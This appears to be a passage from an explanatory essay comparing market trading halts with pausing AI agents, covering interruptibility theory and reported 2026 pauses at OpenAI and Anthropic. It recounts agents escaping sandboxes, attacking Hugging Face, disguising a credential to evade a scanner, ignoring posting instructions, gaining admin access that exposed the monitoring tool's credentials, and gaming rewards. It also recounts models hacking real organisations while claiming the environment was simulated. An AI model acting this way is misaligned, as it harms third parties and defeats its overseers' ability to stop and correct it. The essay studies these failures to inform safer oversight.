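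One answer is to control what agents need instead of the agents. Even an agent on a private computer may have to use a bank, a cloud company or a website, and these could refuse to deal with it during an emergency, as an exchange refuses to match orders during a trading halt. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on important tasks. If an agent broke the rules, the operators of their proposed sandbox would freeze its deposit and cancel its identity.

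This could work in a closed sandbox. On the open internet, every bank and website would have to take part and would need a reliable way to tell agents from people. Some sites, such as Medicare's public statistics portal, are meant to be open to anyone. Tomašev and colleagues also note that safety checks take time and computing power, so agents without them may be cheaper and win customers. They hope buyers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate, but admit it is hard to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. A voluntary pause has the same problem, because the agents enrolled in it would probably be the ones that need it least.

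### Whether the agent would stop

A market halt works without a trading program's cooperation, and the people who run an AI model can also stop it from outside. The model is a program running on a computer, so they can cut off its power, network connection or access to tools. The fast path that Wang and Saxena tested similarly froze trading agents' orders without querying the model.

An external stop works only if the agent can't interfere with it. Traders who expect a halt may sell early (the magnet effect), but they don't try to disable the exchange. An AI agent might learn to avoid a stop by hiding its behaviour or tampering with the controls. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to stop them.

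*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines how training could cause this. It covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. In one example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. Half the time it rains, and a person has to stop the robot and bring it indoors. These interruptions make outdoor work seem less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry.

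Suppose sorting earns 6 points and carrying earns 10. An interrupted robot stands still and earns nothing. Two standard learning methods then give different answers:

- Sarsa learns from what the robot actually did next. It values going outside at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot prefers to sort boxes for 6.
- Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken next. It values going outside at 10, so the robot still goes out, and the interruptions don't affect its choice.

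Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property if it explores enough, and that Sarsa has it after a small change. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the person who can stop it, because being stopped doesn't change what it has learned about the task.

The result is encouraging, but developers usually train language-model agents by strengthening whatever behaviour actually led to reward, which is closer to Sarsa. If a developer counts a stopped run as a failure, training will favour runs that avoid a stop, whether the agent behaved well or merely escaped notice. Leaving stopped runs out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because the runs in which the agent escaped notice remain in the data. OpenAI found a related problem after the July attack.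 Some of its agents had earned rewards in training for answers they got by cheating, which made further cheating more likely.

### When an agent has reason to defer

Safe interruptibility removes a reason for an agent to resist being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines whether an agent could also have a reason to accept it. In the game, an agent considering an action is meant to do what a person would want, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

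Suppose an agent's proposed action is worth +10 to its overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the agent off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and the overseer never makes mistakes, the overseer allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The agent does better by not disabling the off switch, because the overseer's decision reflects information the agent lacks.

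Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose this one gets the decision wrong at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

With an error rate of 10 per cent, waiting is still worth 5. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting, and beyond that the agent does better to ignore the overseer. The limit depends on how confident the agent is:

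| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the agent does better by deferring only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is certain it's right gains nothing from waiting, and any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason not to defer. So an overconfident agent is dangerous even if it means well. If the task is urgent and waiting loses the agent one point, the limit on the overseer's error rate in the first row falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

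The game's strongest assumption is that the agent has the same goal as the person. A developer who rewards high test scores may instead get an agent whose goal is high test scores, and the switch is just an obstacle to that goal. The game also assumes that the agent can't mislead the overseer. An agent that controls what the overseer sees could get approval for almost anything, so approval would not show whether the action was good. The overseer must also understand the action well enough to judge it, which becomes less likely as agents take on work that few people can follow.

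The July agents seem to have broken the first of these assumptions. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but carried on because it still wanted the solution. More uncertainty about people's wishes would probably not have helped, because the agent already had a fairly good idea of what they would want and needed to give that more weight.

The agents sometimes deferred to one another. When one asked the rest to hold while it prepared the next step, others waited. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused until a different agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has one agent and one person, so it doesn't cover a group in which agents can talk each other out of stopping. Nor did the agents reliably obey one another, as one complained in a message that others had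 ignored requests to pause.

If developers can't count on an agent to cooperate, the controls that stop it must be out of its reach. OpenAI's controls may not have been. By 19 July its agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool still raised its alert that day. OpenAI has since added separate layers of network controls, including some designed to stop the programs it runs from changing their own limits. An exchange has never needed such protection for its halts, because a trading firm's software runs on the firm's side of the connection and has no administrator access to the exchange.

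## Whether people could use the pause and restart safely

Once an agent stops when told to, people have to cope with whatever it left unfinished, find out what went wrong and decide when to restart it. A market halt leaves them little to manage in the meantime, because shares stay with their owners and nobody has to operate anything until the reopening auction. A stopped AI agent may leave them much more, depending on its job.

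### Three agents that stop halfway

An agent might be reading 400 papers on battery chemistry for a manufacturer. If it stops after 250, its notes stay in a file, and the agent or a person can continue from the 251st paper the next day. The manufacturer loses some time, but otherwise the agent is about as safe to leave paused as a share whose trading has been halted.

A software migration can be harder to pause safely. An agent might be paused after moving 600,000 of an online shop's million customer accounts to a new database. If the shop runs on the old database until every account has moved, customers notice nothing. But if each account switches over as soon as the agent has moved it, the shop depends on two incomplete databases, and a program that searches only one will miss some orders. Staff can keep both running for a while, finish the job themselves or move the 600,000 accounts back.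 They probably don't have to choose within 15 minutes, but somebody eventually has to finish or reverse the migration, just as somebody had to deal with the shares that Knight Capital still held. Delaying the pause until the agent reaches a convenient stopping point could avoid this problem, but it would also give a faulty agent more time to do damage.

The hardest case is an agent that runs a service other people depend on. Suppose one handles repeat prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies that receives 600 requests an hour. The chain has kept four pharmacists who can each process 20 requests an hour by hand. While the agent is paused, the backlog grows by 600 − (4 × 20) = 520 requests an hour.

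| Length of the pause, with pharmacies open ten hours a day | Requests waiting at the end |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 130 |
| One day | 5,200 |
| 11 days | 57,200 |

The agent could clear 130 requests soon after it restarted, and few patients would notice. Long before the backlog reached 57,200, the chain would have to find people to take over the agent's work, which the pause was meant to avoid. It would need 30 pharmacists to keep up. For this kind of agent, a pause can postpone that takeover only for as long as customers can wait, which may not be long for the payments that members of the AI Consortium were worried about. The chain could switch to another developer's model, but only if somebody had set it up and tested it beforehand and it didn't have the same fault.

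### Pausing training is easier than pausing a service

A paused training run resembles the research agent. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from the last one. If the model hasn't been released, no customers depend on it.

Nearly all the big AI pauses of 2026 were of this easier kind, stopping training, tests or a company's own use of a model. When OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, it said work on customer-facing products was continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These pauses are good evidence of how developers restart, but little evidence of what would happen if a widely used agent stopped.

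Deployed agents get much smaller pauses, usually of one task at a time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how these work for Astra, a model released that September. If the monitoring software pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops without that option. This is understandable, since there may be nobody at a screen to ask. But services that many people rely on presumably often run through that interface, so tasks stop without review where a stop could do the most harm. OpenAI also warns that the checks will sometimes halt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

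### What people can learn in fifteen minutes

Buyers could return to the E-Mini within five seconds because they already had their own estimates of its value. The slower investors who arrive during a 15-minute halt also have their own estimates. When an AI agent stops, there may be nobody with an independent view on whether it is safe.

In 15 minutes, staff might learn from the logs which systems the agent reached and close the route it used. They might also recognise an obvious false alarm. OpenAI gives staff more time to check, but before the pause. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could carry on for about an hour. An exchange stops trading first, and people check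 their data afterwards.

Finding out why an agent misbehaved takes far longer, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that summer. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. More than a month later, it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was real.

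The first search for incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but missed some runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review the flagged transcripts.

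Anthropic was therefore relying on Claude to investigate Claude. This may work well for simple questions, such as whether a model contacted an outside address, but it is riskier when the reviewer has to judge the model's reasons. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed this incident because the reasoning was persuasive. A monitor that relies on the model's own account has much the same weakness as a fund that values shares by their market price and so can't help a falling market recover. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

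Investigators of a stopped AI have an advantage over investigators of a market crash because they can rerun the same moment. Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and it stopped only when they were unmistakable. Another model had stopped its attack in the original incident after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

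These experiments are useful, but they take longer than a short halt allows, and even after all of them Anthropic found no single root cause. Its agreement with METR for an independent investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That would speed up the checking, but if the checking models share the faults of the model they check, more reviews won't add much independent evidence.

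### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several pauses that year.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model escaped its sandbox and got round other controls | The company's own use of that model | No exact length given | New safeguards passed a test based on past failures |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | OpenAI put new security and safety requirements in place |
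| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models with tools | 11 days | OpenAI tested its defences and fixed the flaws it found |
| Anthropic, external security tests | The incidents disclosed on 30 July | Outside tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | New rules for the organisations that run the tests |
| Anthropic, riskier training | The same incidents | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring, plus human review for some tasks |

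None of these accounts mentions an end date fixed in advance. Each pause ended when the company that had ordered it was satisfied.

The July case involved a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another session it split a security credential into two pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

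OpenAI stopped using the model, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor, including a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

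A replay is a sensible condition for a restart, but a model can behave differently each time, so a clean result may be partly due to chance. The model may also behave differently if it takes the replay for a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions less often, but every time they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was unsure what this implied about their behaviour in the real world.

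In August OpenAI restarted its paused AI work in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each remaining workload separately, with safety research among the first. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. US exchanges also reopen shares one by one after a market-wide halt, but they finish within minutes.

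Anthropic's restart was similarly uneven. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some of the riskier training tasks had to wait for human review, and others for better monitoring software. The outside organisations that test its models must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each test and that the task can be solved.

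### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second training pause started on about 20 September. A model in training had found a gap in its sandbox and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand. These details come from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. A Norwegian agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead links the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI disclosed both problems on the same day.

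Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart quickly or find the root cause. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the explanation OpenAI published later that month. Teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the research environment, and some had succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

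This is more than a quick fix, since OpenAI also looked for escape routes the model had not used. But most of the published work covered whether an agent could escape and whether anyone would notice, and much less of it covered why the model had tried to escape. OpenAI avoided part of that question by abandoning that model's training.

Outsiders could confirm only some of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

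OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear. It paused twice in three months, both times after an agent had reached the internet from a sandbox. This looks a little like August 2015, when some shares paused repeatedly because trading had restarted too early. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the September model did much less than the July agents and OpenAI noticed it much sooner.

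### What people can't take back

An exchange can cancel a bad trade because it has authority over the record of who traded what. Developers have similar control over a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned, and piling caveats into its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The reversal was almost complete because nothing had left the company's computers.

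Once an agent has acted in the outside world, the developer usually can't undo what it did. OpenAI quickly closed the entry that its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries credited the model's idea, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did no obvious harm and may have helped the field, but a leaked password or customer's medical history would have been just as hard to take back.

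Fifteen systems installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A company may be able to restore deleted records from a backup and replace stolen credentials, but nobody can be sure of getting copied data back. Anthropic has notified everyone it knows was affected, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those notified can then begin their own repairs, which may take much longer than the pause.

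### Restarting by the clock or by judgement

A market-wide halt ends after 15 minutes, and the auctions go ahead even if regulators are still unsure what happened. In the AI pauses of 2026, by contrast, the system was supposed to stay off while there was doubt. The two defaults give people different reasons to stop a system and to restart it.

A fixed end makes a stop easier to order, because everyone knows the disruption will be short. It also protects investors from officials who might keep a market shut to hide bad news. However, trading can resume before anything has improved, as it did in China in January 2016. An automatic restart after 15 minutes might be fine for an AI agent that had sent an unusual number of emails, but it would be reckless for one that had just broken into another company's servers.

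An open-ended pause gives a developer a reason to find the fault, since it needs to do so to get the system back. But it also makes people more reluctant to stop the system. An engineer who thinks a stop might last three weeks will want more evidence than one who thinks it will last ten minutes. OpenAI hasn't said whether this influenced the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

The company that pays for the delay also usually decides when it ends. Suppose that one more week of pause costs the company $10 million and cuts the chance of a repeat incident from 10 to 5 per cent. A repeat would cause $1 billion of damage, and the company would bear $100 million of it. The extra week would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the company only $5 million, so the company would have a financial reason to restart early.

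- Value of the extra week to the company: 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million
- Value to everyone, including the company: 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

The company does better to restart now, even though the world as a whole would gain five times what the extra week costs. These numbers are invented, and a company that feared lawsuits or new laws might wait longer. OpenAI did accept "great cost and delays" in August. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for its investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the delay to its research presumably cost much more. The expense continued after the restart, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

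A company can also choose the wrong condition for restarting. After the crash of 4 July, OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its tests before those in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board, which probably held the best evidence. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of the restart. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

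Anthropic's April freeze is a better example of an open-ended pause. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so for about a month it allowed no changes to those already in use. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, such as ways to cheat, and reinstated each only after it was fixed and re-certified. Reviewers who knew the tasks could check them individually against a written standard, which is much easier than deciding whether a whole model is safe. Even so, they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

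When trading in a single share pauses, the exchange tries a reopening auction after five minutes but extends the pause if the orders don't balance. The exchange can't restart trading on its own judgment alone, because buyers have to commit their own money at the reopening price. Outside reviewers such as METR are the nearest equivalent in AI. They can make it harder for a company to deceive itself, but they need access and time, and they don't lose money if they approve a restart too soon.

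### Restarting while rivals keep going

Competition makes a pause harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control their capabilities. The company argued that if one developer pauses while less careful rivals carry on, that developer loses ground and the world may be no safer. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless each paused some work on their own that summer, so the objection hasn't prevented short, partial pauses. The objection is stronger for a developer that still hasn't found the fault after two months.

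A coordinated pause would reduce the pressure to restart early. By late August, Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

The developers would still have to agree on how such a pause ends. A common restart date would be easy to check, and nobody would gain by rushing, but companies that weren't ready would restart along with the rest. If each company could restart once it met a safety standard, the first to pass would gain a lead, so every company would want to pass early and have its rivals examined strictly. US exchanges had a small version of this problem until 2017, when they agreed that other venues would normally wait for the listing exchange to reopen a paused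 share, but AI developers have no equivalent body to wait for.
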